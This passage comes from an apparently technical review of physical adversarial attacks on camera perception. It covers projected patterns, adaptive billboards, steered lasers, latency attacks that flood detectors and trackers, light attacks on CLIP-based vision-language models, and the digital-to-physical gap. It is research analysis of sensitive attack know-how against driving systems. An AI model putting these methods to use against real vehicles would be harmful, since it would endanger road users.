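This is the strongest evidence for VIPA's main idea, because the rest of the method stayed the same. With one view, the untargeted success rate was no better than SPAA's or CAPAA's in the main test, though the comparison is rough because the scenes differ. A three-dimensional simulator therefore seems to help mainly by letting the attacker average over many views. The gains had not levelled off at 18 views, especially for targeted attacks.

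Part of the gain may have come from stronger patterns, since the change to the camera's picture was about a fifth larger with 18 views than with one. Athalye's group similarly found that covering more transformations requires a more visible perturbation. But strength alone is unlikely to explain the result, because SPAA's strongest patterns in the main test were more visible than VIPA's and succeeded less often.

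An attack can also have a low average detection confidence and still fail from some viewpoints. Suppose a detector's confidence in an object is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 from four viewpoints with one adversarial image, and 0.35 from all four with another. Minimising the average would select the first image, which averages 0.30. But with a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector would still find the object from the fourth viewpoint, whereas the second image would hide it from all four.

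*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem for printed car camouflage by focusing the optimisation more on the viewpoints and lighting where the attack was weakest. In simulation, this lowered the average precision of six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068 on a scale of 0 to 1. The camouflage was already very effective without this step, so the improvement was small in absolute terms. VIPA averages its loss over all views equally, and its results do not show whether the failures cluster at particular angles.

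### How dynamic the scene can be

In VIPA's tests, the camera moved to a new position, stopped, and took a photograph 200 milliseconds after each pattern appeared. Because each photograph was taken separately with the camera still, the results do not include motion blur or exposure changes caused by camera movement, and they do not show how many consecutive video frames the attack would survive.

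VIPA's tests covered a wide range of angles. For the envelope, the only scene whose positions the main paper gives in detail, the camera stood up to 57 degrees to one side and 47 degrees to the other. The distance varied only from 0.63 to 0.75 metres, so the object's size in the picture changed by a factor of about 1.2. In SLAP's road test, the car approached from about 18 metres to 7, which made the sign appear about 2.6 times larger. VIPA is therefore good evidence on changes of angle at close range, but little evidence on a car's approach.

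The object has to stay still from the first photograph to the end of the attack. Even a slight movement can break the alignment between the projector, the camera and the surface, and the researchers often had to start again because of this. Training the simulator took about 15 minutes per scene and computing the attack another 30 to 45, plus the time to take the photographs. Deng and colleagues say their simulator is not meant for moving objects or large changes in ambient light, and outdoors the light could change considerably within an hour.

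Some road scenes still fit VIPA's assumption that the camera moves while the projector and surface stay still, such as a car passing a projector aimed at a fixed sign. But a three-dimensional model adds little for a flat sign, since SLAP could already imitate changes of angle with simple image transformations. The model should help more with objects that have depth, such as parked cars, though the researchers had trouble with a dark basketball, which reflected too little light, and a potted plant, whose leaves hid one another.

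The choice of target label can matter as much as the viewpoint. VIPA succeeded most often at making the classifiers label a jersey as a sweatshirt, and none of the methods tested could make them label a teddy bear as sunscreen from various test views. A pattern that changes the picture by two or three levels apparently cannot make one object resemble a very different one.

### Transfer to vision-language models

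An image that works from many viewpoints may still fail on a different model. Lou's printed camouflage, computed against YOLOv3, reduced that detector's average precision in simulation from 0.53 to 0.02. Average precision fell much less on two larger vision models, from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP.

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of projected light on vision-language models. Its attack, MSLA, adds a triangle of coloured light to the scene. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for its corners. A genetic algorithm keeps the triangles that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label, then combines their numbers and makes random changes. It repeats this for up to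 200 rounds. The attack needs access only to the model's output probabilities.

The researchers first edited triangles into 300 photographs and tested four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels, on them. They compared MSLA with the attack in *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), which digitally changes the lighting of a whole picture. The table gives the share of pictures each version labelled correctly.

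| Model | Unaltered | Changed lighting | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 51% | 11% |

The triangle could cover at most about 5% of a square picture, so these are large effects for a small area. However, the researchers blended it in at 50% opacity. If this was an ordinary blend, it could darken bright areas, as AdvCP's could, and would also wash out the detail underneath. Success rose steeply with opacity. The comparison lacks a random triangle of the same size and opacity, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

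Zhao and colleagues then gave the edited pictures to models that answer questions about images. The share of correct answers fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5, from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6, and from 68% to 15% for InstructBLIP. The search did not target these models directly, but they use CLIP-type image encoders, and the researchers had computed the triangles against CLIP encoders. An error in a shared component can therefore carry over to the models built on it. The result is weaker evidence about models with a different encoder. It is also little evidence about the leading systems of late 2026, because the tested models date from 2023 and early 2024 and have at most 7 billion parameters.

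For the physical tests, the researchers shone the triangle onto real objects with a torch and filmed each scene for five to seven seconds using a phone on a tripod, so these videos do not test changes of viewpoint. The models made serious mistakes on some frames, such as calling a backpack a vase, but the researchers chose those frames as examples and give no overall rate for questions or captions.

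They did measure per-frame success rates for the CLIP models. OpenAI CLIP had been the most vulnerable to pictures with edited triangles and EVA-CLIP the least, but under real light from the torch, the attack worked better on EVA-CLIP than on OpenAI CLIP. A model's vulnerability to the edited pictures was therefore a poor guide to its vulnerability to the torch in these tests, though with so few physical scenes, the reversal may be due to chance or to the choice of objects.

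## Images changed while the scene moves

An attacker can also adjust to a moving scene by sensing it during the attack and changing the image in response. This takes a light source and a sensor, usually a camera that watches the victim's car or the surfaces around it. Each image then has to work only briefly and from roughly one position, rather than from every position as a fixed image must. A phantom stop sign that flashes in a billboard advertisement does not adjust to the scene, because it appears on schedule whether or not a car is approaching.

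Researchers have tried three ways of adjusting an attack while it runs. The first is to choose from a set of images computed in advance, as Chahe and colleagues did when their screen switched between images for near, middle and far positions. The second is to steer a simple beam with a policy, a network trained to turn the current state of the scene into a setting for the light. The third is to have a program assemble a new image from prepared parts. In all three, the attacker finishes the slow optimisation against a model before the attack begins, because a moving car leaves no time for it afterwards.

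### The time budget

Each adjusted image appears some time after the attacker's sensor records the scene. If the delay is *t* seconds, a car travelling at *v* metres per second moves *v* · *t* metres before the new image appears. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car moves 2.8 metres during a delay of 200 milliseconds.

The table converts published timings into distances. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DetStorm, a projector attack that updates its image 28.8 times a second on average. *Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2024) reports timings for its own laser policy and for two earlier attacks, AdvLB and AdvLS, which search for a new beam setting for each scene. The time for Overload, an attack on image files, comes from Muller's group.

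| Attack | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| DetStorm | 35 milliseconds | 0.48 metres |
| Embodied Laser Attack | 0.13 to 0.22 seconds | 1.8 to 3.1 metres |
| AdvLS | 0.5 to 2.8 seconds | 6 to 38 metres |
| AdvLB | 7 to 19 seconds | 99 to 258 metres |
| Overload | 3 minutes | 2.5 kilometres |

How much a distance matters depends on what is moving. When a car is 10 metres from a fixed sign and approaching it, the sign grows by 5% in the car's camera image over the next 0.48 metres and by 38% over the next 2.8. Expectation over transformation (EOT) can easily cover a 5% change in size, so a delay of 35 milliseconds hardly weakens the attack. If the lit surface is moving, the light lands in the wrong place. On a 4.5-metre car driving across the projector's beam, an error of 0.48 metres shifts the pattern by about a tenth of the car's length, and an error of 2.8 metres shifts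 it by more than half.

DetStorm's 35 milliseconds apparently covers only computation, since three computing steps account for nearly all of it. If the attacker's camera and projector each added one frame of delay at 30 frames per second, the total delay would be about 100 milliseconds, and the car would travel 1.4 metres in that time. Delay matters less when the adjustments are coarse. With only three distance groups, an image is out of date only briefly after the car moves from one group to the next.

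### Billboards that respond to the car

The earliest adaptive attacks grew out of a printed one. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) computed a single billboard image meant to mislead a steering model for the whole time a car drives past. A steering model is a network that turns each camera frame into a steering angle without a separate detector, tracker or planner. The image had to mislead the model in nearly every frame, because the model might correct an error in one frame as soon as it received the next. In physical tests, the average steering error reached 26 degrees. The researchers calculated that an error of about 16 degrees takes a car at 40 miles per hour one metre off course in 0.2 seconds.

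Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, replaced the printed image with a video screen. A camera in the billboard estimates the approaching car's position and direction, and the screen shows the image computed for that position. The attacker first decides on a path for the car and works out the steering angle it requires at each point. The image *M* should then minimise

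Σ*ᵢ* E[ | *N*(*t*(*f*(*Cᵢ*, *M*))) − *sᵢ* | ] + TV(*M*).

*Cᵢ* is the car's camera picture from position *i*, and *f* pastes the image into the part of the picture showing the billboard. *N* is the steering angle the network then outputs, and *sᵢ* is the angle the attacker wants. The random changes, *t*, include small shifts, blur and altered brightness, as in EOT, and TV is the same smoothness term as in SLAP.

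This creates a circular problem, because the right images depend on where the car will be, and the car's position depends on the images it has already recorded. Patel's group solved this by computing an image for the starting position, simulating the car's response, adding the new position to the set and computing again, until the images and the path were consistent with each other. The method accounts for the swerving that Yang and Boloor's group expected to spoil such attacks.

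Patel and colleagues tried to force two manoeuvres in CARLA, a driving simulator. A changing sequence of images made a car that was driving straight cross to the wrong side of the road, which a single image failed to do. A single image was enough to make a car go straight on instead of turning right. The sequence also worked in heavy rain with traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. They gave no success rates, so these demonstrations show that a changing image can do something a fixed one could not, but not how often it works.

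The later journal article from Patel's group, *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (2022), also reports results from the CARLA simulator, which may not carry over to a real screen. The group relied on random changes in brightness and colour and had no model of the screen like Chahe's SIT-Net, though steering a car along a chosen path probably requires fine control. The attack was also white-box, against a small network that received images of only 200 by 88 pixels.

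Changing the image has given a modest advantage where researchers have measured it. In Chahe's tests it added at most about ten percentage points. In *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023) compared fixed patches with patches that adapt to the observer's position, over whole paths of movement. The adaptive patches had an advantage in targeted success of more than 10% overall and up to 15% for some classes, mainly when the camera was moving towards the object. The comparison was less clear when the researchers also counted the chance that the defender would detect the attack.

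### A laser steered by a learned policy

The Embodied Laser Attack (ELA) runs in a loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. The attacker cannot see the victim's camera picture, so a fixed roadside sensor watches the car. A small network takes the car's position and size in the sensor's picture and predicts where the traffic sign appears in the car's camera picture. For a round sign, it predicts the centre, length, width and tilt of the ellipse that the sign forms. In the simulator, the overlap between the predicted and true regions averaged 0.91 to 0.97 for four kinds of sign, where 1 is a perfect match. The network learns only how the car's position and size in the sensor's picture relate to the sign's shape in the car's picture, so moving the sensor or sign would probably require new training.

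The policy then receives the predicted region and the laser beam's current angle, width and colour, and outputs new values for the beam. Sun, Huang and Wei trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. The policy received a reward for fooling the classifiers, which shrank with every extra step it took. The penalty for a failed attempt was larger when the classifiers were more confident, and narrow beams received a bonus. In each frame, the policy starts from the beam it used in the previous one, which saves time because neighbouring frames are similar.

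The table gives the share of frames that DenseNet121 misclassified under ELA and under a single fixed beam chosen by EOT. The researchers did not use DenseNet121 to train the policy.

| Sign | Fixed beam | ELA |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 21% | 73% |
| Speed limit 60 | 9% | 48% |
| Speed limit 90 | 11% | 49% |
| Stop | 0% | 16% |

ELA's advantage over the fixed beam is much larger than the gains from changing an image on a screen. This is probably because a beam has only three settings, so no single beam works in many frames, while a detailed pattern can combine features that work from different positions. Projected images are more like screen images in this respect, so they may gain less from a learned policy than a laser does.

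Sun, Huang and Wei also tested random beams, a comparison that many studies of projected light omit. On another classifier, ResNet101, random beams caused errors in at most 13% of frames, compared with 39% to 65% for beams chosen by the policy, so the choice of beam mattered, not just the presence of a bright stripe. But each figure comes from 100 frames of a single simulated drive, so small differences between signs mean little.

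In what the paper calls verification in the physical world, one person held up a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera, and the researchers added the laser beam to the recorded video. The success rate ranged from 44% to 68% across five conditions and was highest at night. This doesn't show that a real laser works better in the dark, because no laser light reached the sign. The test also leaves out the effect of delay, because a recording can be paused until the policy makes its decision, while a real car would keep moving.

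### False objects projected onto nearby surfaces

DetStorm is meant to slow a perception system down rather than make it misread a particular object. Security researchers call this an availability attack, or a latency attack when the delay comes from extra computation. The projected patterns produce false detections that leave non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the tracker with too many boxes to compare.

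NMS compares boxes in pairs. If it deletes none of *n* boxes, it makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. The tracker then compares each remaining box with every object it is already following, including false objects from earlier frames. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in many other systems, where an attacker increases the number of intermediate items so that a later stage needs more computation. These systems include language models made to generate very long outputs.

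Earlier latency attacks spread one pattern over the whole picture, but a projector cannot do this because some of the picture is sky. Muller and colleagues found that patterns computed from dark pictures worked only on dark surfaces. They therefore split the picture into zones by type of surface, such as road, car, building or person, and left out surfaces that cannot show a projection. Before the attack, they computed one pattern for each of 119 surface types, with white-box access to the detector. The optimiser raises the confidence of false boxes only until they pass the detector's threshold, and reduces the overlap between them so that NMS keeps them.

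During the attack, a network labels each part of the attacker's camera picture by surface type. The program looks up the pattern for each type, cuts it to the shape of the labelled part and joins the pieces into one image for the projector. Labelling the surfaces takes about 97% of the computing time. The loop is fast because it doesn't use the victim's detector.

The drawback of this speed is that every surface of the same type gets the same pattern. DetStorm uses one "car" pattern for both white and black cars, although the colours a projector can produce on them are very different. SLAP and OPAD measure the surface first, whereas DetStorm relies on strong light. The brightest part of its pattern was on average 81% brighter than the surroundings, and 69% brighter at night. If those figures refer to light on the surface, the projector would have to add nearly 15,000 lux on a sunny day at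 18,000 lux, compared with the roughly 800 lux that SLAP's projector put on a sign.

How much the zones contribute is also uncertain. In simulated tests, Muller's group compared DetStorm with Phantom Sponges, an earlier attack that uses one pattern everywhere, and confined both to the same surfaces. By the group's measure, DetStorm produced only 4% more false objects, so matching patterns to surfaces did little to increase the number that survived NMS. DetStorm's increase in processing time was 55% to 410% larger, depending on the processor, but this may come from other differences in how the two attacks place their boxes.

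#### Delays outdoors

Muller and colleagues carried out 34 trials in residential and commercial areas with an autonomous test car, 15 of them in daytime. They recorded the car's camera while it drove along roads, turned, parked and reversed, with a person in control throughout. Later, with the car stationary, they ran the recordings through the detector YOLOv5, NMS and a tracker on five processors.

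| Processor | Normal delay | Average delay under attack | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti (in the test car) | 0.06 s | 1.79 s | 3 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

On every processor, the longest delays were greater than in the group's simulated tests. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 25 metres during the test car's average delay and 2.4 metres during the RTX 3080's, so the effect depends heavily on the processor. The much-quoted figure of 8.1 seconds comes from a small embedded board, not from the test car's computer. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* (2025) describes the 8.1 seconds as a slowdown in decision-making, but the researchers measured only perception, and no driving system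 made decisions from the delayed results.

The normal delays come from a public set of driving videos, not from the same streets with the projector off. Busier scenes could therefore explain some of the increase, but hardly a 29-fold rise on the test car's processor. The choice of software probably matters more. The researchers ran the trackers in Python, a comparatively slow language, and tracking accounted for 42% of the delay under attack, compared with 41% for NMS and 17% for the detector. A commercial tracker written for speed might process the same number of boxes much faster.

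The paper does not report the ambient light in lux or separate delays for the daytime trials, so the trials cannot show how quickly the effect weakens as the surroundings get brighter. Ambient light was the most important factor in SLAP's tests.

Three other limits make the attack harder to use than the table suggests:

- **Access to the model.** A pattern computed against one detector did not slow down any other, even another size of YOLOv5. In 63% of cases, the transferred pattern suppressed real objects instead. Such suppression is dangerous too, but it is a different and less predictable attack.
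- **Surface area.** Delays began to rise sharply only when the attacker could light about 60% of the picture. With 82% available, the number of false objects was still only a fifth of its maximum.
- **Distance.** The outdoor trials covered distances of up to 8 metres. A car at 50 km/h travels that far in 0.6 seconds, which is about 17 updates of the projected image.

The trials show that projected patterns can flood a real camera's pictures with false objects while the car is moving. They are weaker evidence that adjusting the image in real time made this possible, because the group did not repeat the drives with a fixed pattern. In a separate test, a fixed pattern on a flat wall reached nearly its full effect from every angle at 3 metres, but had no effect from most angles at 1 metre.

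#### The simulated junction

Muller's group tested what a delay could do to a car by running Autoware, an open-source driving system that uses a camera and lidar, in the CARLA simulator. The simulated car approached a junction blocked by a stalled vehicle while an attacker at the roadside projected patterns onto that vehicle. Whenever the delay reached 0.27 seconds, the camera system failed to detect the vehicle in time. In clear weather, the lidar detected it at the last moment and the car braked at about 8 metres per second squared, nearly twice the limit the researchers cite for safe braking. In rain, the lidar missed the vehicle too, and the car hit it every time.

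The result depends on the speed, the distance and the rain. A car further away has more time to recover, so 0.27 seconds is not a general safety limit. The average outdoor delay exceeded 0.27 seconds on the test car's processor and the two embedded boards, while the RTX 3070 and 3080 exceeded it only in their worst cases.

#### Contrary evidence

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) are far more sceptical. Monteuuis and Petit also worked on DetStorm. The three researchers tested leading published attacks on NMS with different processors, model formats and levels of numerical precision. The attacks did not produce the claimed delays or transfer to other models, and later stages could tolerate the delays they did cause. Three defences also worked. They concluded that NMS latency attacks "are just fantasy" in their current form.

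DetStorm's results do not fit easily with Monteuuis's conclusion about NMS attacks. Muller and colleagues rebuilt their detector in a faster, lower-precision format, which cut the normal running time by 7.6%, but under attack this version was 8.1% slower than the original. Tracking also caused as much of DetStorm's delay as NMS did, so that conclusion covers only part of the delay. In both studies, however, patterns did not transfer between models, and Monteuuis's tests are a good reason not to generalise from delays measured on one set of research software.

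### Detectors without NMS

Detectors without NMS, such as YOLO26, lack one of DetStorm's two main sources of delay. They evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes in every frame, so their running time does not depend on how many objects they report. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tracker behind such a detector is still vulnerable. Its attack adds boxes, unlike tracker hijacking, which shifts them.

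TrackFlood changes pixels to maximise the number of detections above the threshold and to spread them across the picture, because false boxes in nearly the same place may become one tracked object, while boxes far apart become separate objects. The researchers computed one fixed perturbation for each detector and applied it to 593 frames of driving video not used to compute it. They ran everything on one embedded computer for vehicles and robots, and counted a frame as late if processing took more than 33 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames per second.

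The table shows total processing time with ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, relative to normal. The share of late frames is in brackets. Pixel limits are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Largest change per pixel | YOLOv10 | YOLO26 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 1.47× (0%) | 1.18× (0%) | 1.09× (0%) |
| 16 levels | 2.59× (0%) | 3.08× (0%) | 1.41× (0%) |
| 32 levels | 6.90× (62%) | 3.10× (0%) | 1.90× (26%) |

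The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, so the slowdown came from the tracker. Removing NMS therefore moves the weakness to the tracker instead of eliminating it. At the usual limit of 8 levels, however, the slowdown was harmless with this tracker. With YOLOv10, 99% of frames finished within 10 milliseconds, less than a third of the time available. With OC-SORT, a slower tracker, processing took 13.5 times as long at 32 levels and every frame was late.

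These delays are thousandths of a second, whereas DetStorm's on older processors were whole seconds. The two studies used different detectors, trackers and numbers of false objects, so the difference doesn't measure how much removing NMS helps. Still, TrackFlood is better evidence about current systems because it tested recent detectors on an embedded computer that might run them. Many of its false objects were chairs, umbrellas and other things that a driving system could discard before tracking, so the delay in a real car might be even shorter.

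Gu's group changed image files directly and left projected light to future work. A projector like SLAP's can easily produce changes of 32 levels in dim surroundings, but it can't produce even 8 in full sun. TrackFlood could also change nearly every pixel the camera recorded, including the sky. A projector at night could make stronger changes over a smaller area, but no one has measured whether they would make a tracker miss its deadlines when it is fed by a detector without NMS.

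## What the gap between digital and physical attacks consists of

An attack that works on edited image files usually works less well, and occasionally better, on a real scene filmed by a camera. Researchers call this difference in success the digital-to-physical gap. Depending on what causes the gap, projectors and screens might narrow it, because an attacker can check how the image looks in the scene and adjust it, unlike a printed sticker.

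### Five parts of the gap

Five things can go wrong between the attacker's file and the victim's model. Some colours may be impossible to reproduce in the scene. Blur and noise may hide fine detail. The image may be slightly out of place. The camera may record it from an angle the attacker did not plan for. The image may also appear after the scene has changed.

An experimenter can separate these parts by adding them one at a time. Let *S*₀ be the success rate on edited files, *S*₁ the rate once the colours are limited to reachable ones, *S*₂ the rate with blur and noise as well, and so on up to *S*₅, the rate in the real, moving scene. The gap is then

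*S*₀ − *S*₅ = (*S*₀ − *S*₁) + (*S*₁ − *S*₂) + … + (*S*₄ − *S*₅),

and each bracket is the cost of one part. The costs depend on the order, because the parts interact. If a pattern survives either blur or a small shift but fails under both, whichever comes second takes all the blame.

Existing experiments each isolate one or two parts of the gap. Chahe's screen images never worked without a model of the screen's colours and sharpness, and VIPA's targeted success rate rose from 10% to 52% as the number of views it averaged over rose from 1 to 18. These tests used different models and scenes, so their losses in success cannot be added together.

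| Part | How to measure it | Advantage of light over print | New problem with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Compare a chart of plain colours with a photograph of it | The attacker can recalibrate on the spot | A projector cannot darken a surface, and ambient light shrinks its range |
| Blur and noise | Photograph a sharp edge, and one image many times | No printer dots, and a bright image stands out in a dim scene | Poor focus and coarse pixels from projectors; moiré, glare and flicker from screens |
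| Misalignment | Compare where chosen points should appear with where they do | The attacker can shift the image | A projection slips when the projector or surface moves |
| Viewpoint | Repeat the test from several camera positions | The attacker can switch images as one camera moves | An image chosen for one camera may not suit another |
| Delay | Time how long a new image takes to appear | None, since a sticker has no delay | Every correction arrives late |

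Misalignment mainly affects projected attacks, because a sticker or screen fixed to an object moves with it. The size of the effect also depends on the attack. SLAP divides its image into a 25-by-25 grid, so on a sign 75 cm wide each cell is 3 cm across, and a 3 cm shift puts every colour where its neighbour should be. The same shift would hardly affect a projected image of a pedestrian.

Coarse pixels may explain why a pattern projected onto a wall in DetStorm worked from 3 metres but failed from most angles at 1 metre. Muller and colleagues suggest that the nearer camera picked up flaws in the projector's resolution. They add that at some angles the camera could not capture the whole wall, so the test does not separate the two causes.

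### The argument that light closes the gap

Work on projection models and adaptive images invites the following argument:

1. The gap is signal lost between the file and the camera.
2. An attacker can measure and model that loss.
3. An attacker with a camera can correct for it faster than the scene changes.
4. A faithful copy of the perturbation keeps its effect.

Therefore, controllable light closes the gap. Each premise is partly true, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

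### Lost signal and spare margin

Printed ballots are a good test of the claim that the gap consists of lost signal, because scanning a flat page involves no delay and almost no change of viewpoint. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. They added faint noise to 500 empty bubbles so that the classifiers would read them as filled, then printed and scanned the results. The table gives the share of bubbles misread when the noise changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, a change the researchers judged unnoticeable in print.

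| Classifier | Misread as files | Misread after printing |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (a weighted sum of the pixels) | 100% | 100% |
| CaiT (a transformer) | 100% | 86% |
| Twins (a transformer) | 100% | 16% |
| ResNet-20 (a convolutional network) | 100% | 4% |
| VGG-16 (a convolutional network) | 100% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN (a small convolutional network) | 100% | 0% |

The researchers computed separate noise for each classifier but used the same printer and scanner throughout. The loss of attack success from printing therefore ranged from none to total, depending on the classifier and its noise. The SVM result slightly overstates the attack's success, since that classifier also misread about 15% of the unaltered empty bubbles after printing.

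Mahmood and colleagues attribute the damage to misalignment in the scanner, changes in intensity, and dithering (the dot patterns a laser printer uses to imitate grey). But they also passed every scan through a denoising network, which the attack was not designed to handle. Some of the gap may therefore have arisen in the victim's software, after scanning.

The gap also depends on the attack's margin, which is how far it pushes the model's score past the point where the label changes. Suppose two altered files fool a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, one scoring 0.51 and the other 0.95. If printing lowers both scores by 0.2, only the second still works. A digital success rate counts both files as successes, so it doesn't show this difference.

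A lack of margin may help explain why the attack in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) worked less well on photographs than on digital files. The attack covers small parts of a picture with thin coloured bars and uses the model's confidence scores to choose their positions, angles and colours. The researchers photographed the altered pictures with a phone held straight, 20 cm away, and classified the photographs with ResNet-50. Success fell from 99% on the files to 46% on the photographs. IMPACT, a rival attack that uses irregular patches, fell from 85% to 52% under a similar procedure.

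The camera was so close and square to the picture that viewpoint and delay can have contributed very little. Colour, blur, noise and slight misalignment were apparently enough to halve the success rate. STROKE would be fragile for two reasons: its untargeted search stops as soon as the model's label changes, which leaves little margin, and the bars in the main tests were only one or two pixels wide. If blur spread each pixel evenly over three, a one-pixel bar would keep a third of its contrast and a two-pixel bar two-thirds, while the middle of a ten-pixel patch would keep all of it.

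Gupta and colleagues could have tested the blur explanation by comparing photographs of circles and bars, but they report no photographs of the circles. In digital files, circles about seven pixels across worked nearly as well as bars, with 97% success on ResNet-50 compared with 99% for bars, so photographs of both would have shown whether wider shapes survive better.

The paper also does not state whether the pictures were on paper or on a screen, so the test is evidence about photographing adversarial images in general, not displays in particular. It gives no error rate for photographs of unaltered pictures. That rate was 20% in Kurakin's print test, and a similar rate here would mean that photography alone caused some of the 46%. The number of photographs is also missing. If there were 50 for each method, the six-point difference between STROKE and IMPACT would amount to three photographs,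 so their reversed order may be due to chance.

### Measuring and modelling the loss

The claim that an attacker can model the loss has the most support, since SLAP's colour model had an estimated error of under 1% per channel. But accurately predicting colours does not guarantee accurately predicting whether an attack will succeed. At 300 lux, SLAP's pattern nearly always hid the stop sign from Mask-RCNN in simulation but rarely did so in the real video. Sensor noise and moiré also vary from frame to frame, so a model can predict only their typical strength.

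A rough model may be enough when the attack doesn't require precision. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a projector to slow down a tracker, much as DetStorm does. It cycles through several patterns, some producing wide false boxes and others narrow ones. Boxes of a new shape don't match the objects in the tracker's memory, so the tracker adds new objects. Each pattern is meant to return before the tracker deletes the objects that pattern added. The time per frame grows roughly as *K* · *M*², where *K* is the number of boxes in the frame and *M* is the number of objects in memory.

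Ma and colleagues trained a small colour network on plain colours projected indoors and used expectation over transformation (EOT) to cover variations in colour, position and shape. They then projected one set of patterns at two places in car parks, filmed them with a moving camera and processed the video on three computers. The table compares these results with those from edited driving footage, averaged over the computers and scenes.

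| Tracker | Objects in memory, edited footage | Objects in memory, projected | Delay, edited footage | Delay, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 2,376 | 1,847 | 3.3 s | 1.5 s |
| OC-SORT | 2,256 | 1,455 | 4.1 s | 0.9 s |
| BoostTrack+ | 3,471 | 2,452 | 17.4 s | 4.7 s |

Overall, the average delay fell from 8.3 seconds in the digital attack to 2.5 in the physical one, or to about 30%, while the number of objects in memory fell only to 71%. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because if *K* and *M* both fall to 71%, *K* · *M*² falls to 0.71³, or 36%. The same experiment therefore shows a moderate gap in false objects and a large one in delay, so a reader given only one figure could easily misjudge how well the projection worked.

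The comparison is not strictly paired, because the edited footage came from public driving videos and the projections from car parks. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited surface area, the lighting, the backgrounds and the camera angles, but their test cannot separate the effects of these factors. The second site was about twice as bright as the first, which should have weakened the projection, yet delays there were slightly longer for every tracker on every computer. Some other difference between the sites, perhaps the area available for projection, probably mattered more than brightness.

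### Keeping up with the scene

The conditions that cause the gap change at different speeds. Daylight usually changes over minutes, so an attacker projecting onto a fixed surface has time to remeasure its colours, but a car's position changes within tens of milliseconds. DetStorm updates in about 35 milliseconds, which is fast enough to move a prepared pattern, but it does not measure how the new surface reflects light. VIPA measures the surface but needs about an hour for each scene. The claim that correction can be faster than changes in the scene is therefore reasonable for moving or swapping prepared images, but unsupported for computing new ones.

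The attacker's camera also records the scene from its own position and with its own exposure, so the attacker has to infer what the victim's camera records. The Embodied Laser Attack predicted the sign's position in the victim's picture very well, but only in a simulator and only for the sign's outline. Predicting colours and exposure as well would be harder.

SlowPerception made no real-time corrections. Its method specifies which pattern should appear in which frame, but in the car parks the researchers played the patterns in a repeating loop without matching them to the camera's frames. The attack still caused delays averaging more than two seconds, which is good evidence that some attacks tolerate poor timing. DetStorm did adjust its images, but its outdoor trials had no fixed pattern for comparison, so they can't show whether the adjustment helped.

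### Close copies and printed ballots

A perfect copy of an adversarial image keeps its effect, because a model normally gives the same output for the same pixel values. No projector or printer makes perfect copies, so it matters whether a closer copy is also more effective.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot bubbles to compare six attacks on four classifiers. Some of the attacks limit the size of the noise, and others limit the number of pixels they change. The researchers then compared the noise in each scan with the noise in the original file. Lower pixel error and higher structural similarity mean a closer match. The success rates below are averages over the four classifiers at noise levels that a panel of election-security experts judged imperceptible.

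| Limit on the noise | Success on files | Success after printing | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 75% | 22% | 0.062 | 0.442 |
| Sum of all changes | 63% | 30% | 0.069 | 0.415 |
| Sum of squared changes | 75% | 25% | 0.058 | 0.474 |
| One pixel | 3% | 0% | 0.054 | 0.481 |
| 20 pixels, each with a limited change | 24% | 3% | 0.078 | 0.250 |
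| One pixel, adjusted to the local texture | 25% | 2% | 0.068 | 0.455 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that attacks were not more successful when printing reproduced them more closely. Their main example is the one-pixel attack, which printing reproduced best on both of these measures but which never worked in print. But it barely worked on digital files either, so there was almost no effect for printing to remove. The example is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a faithfully copied attack keeps its effect.

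The three attacks in the top rows make a better comparison because all of them worked well on files. Of the three, the attack that limits the sum of changes was printed least accurately, including on a third measure that compares the distribution of values. Yet it kept about half of its success, while the other two kept about a third. This comparison still covers only three attacks, and most of the advantage in print came from one classifier, VGG-16.

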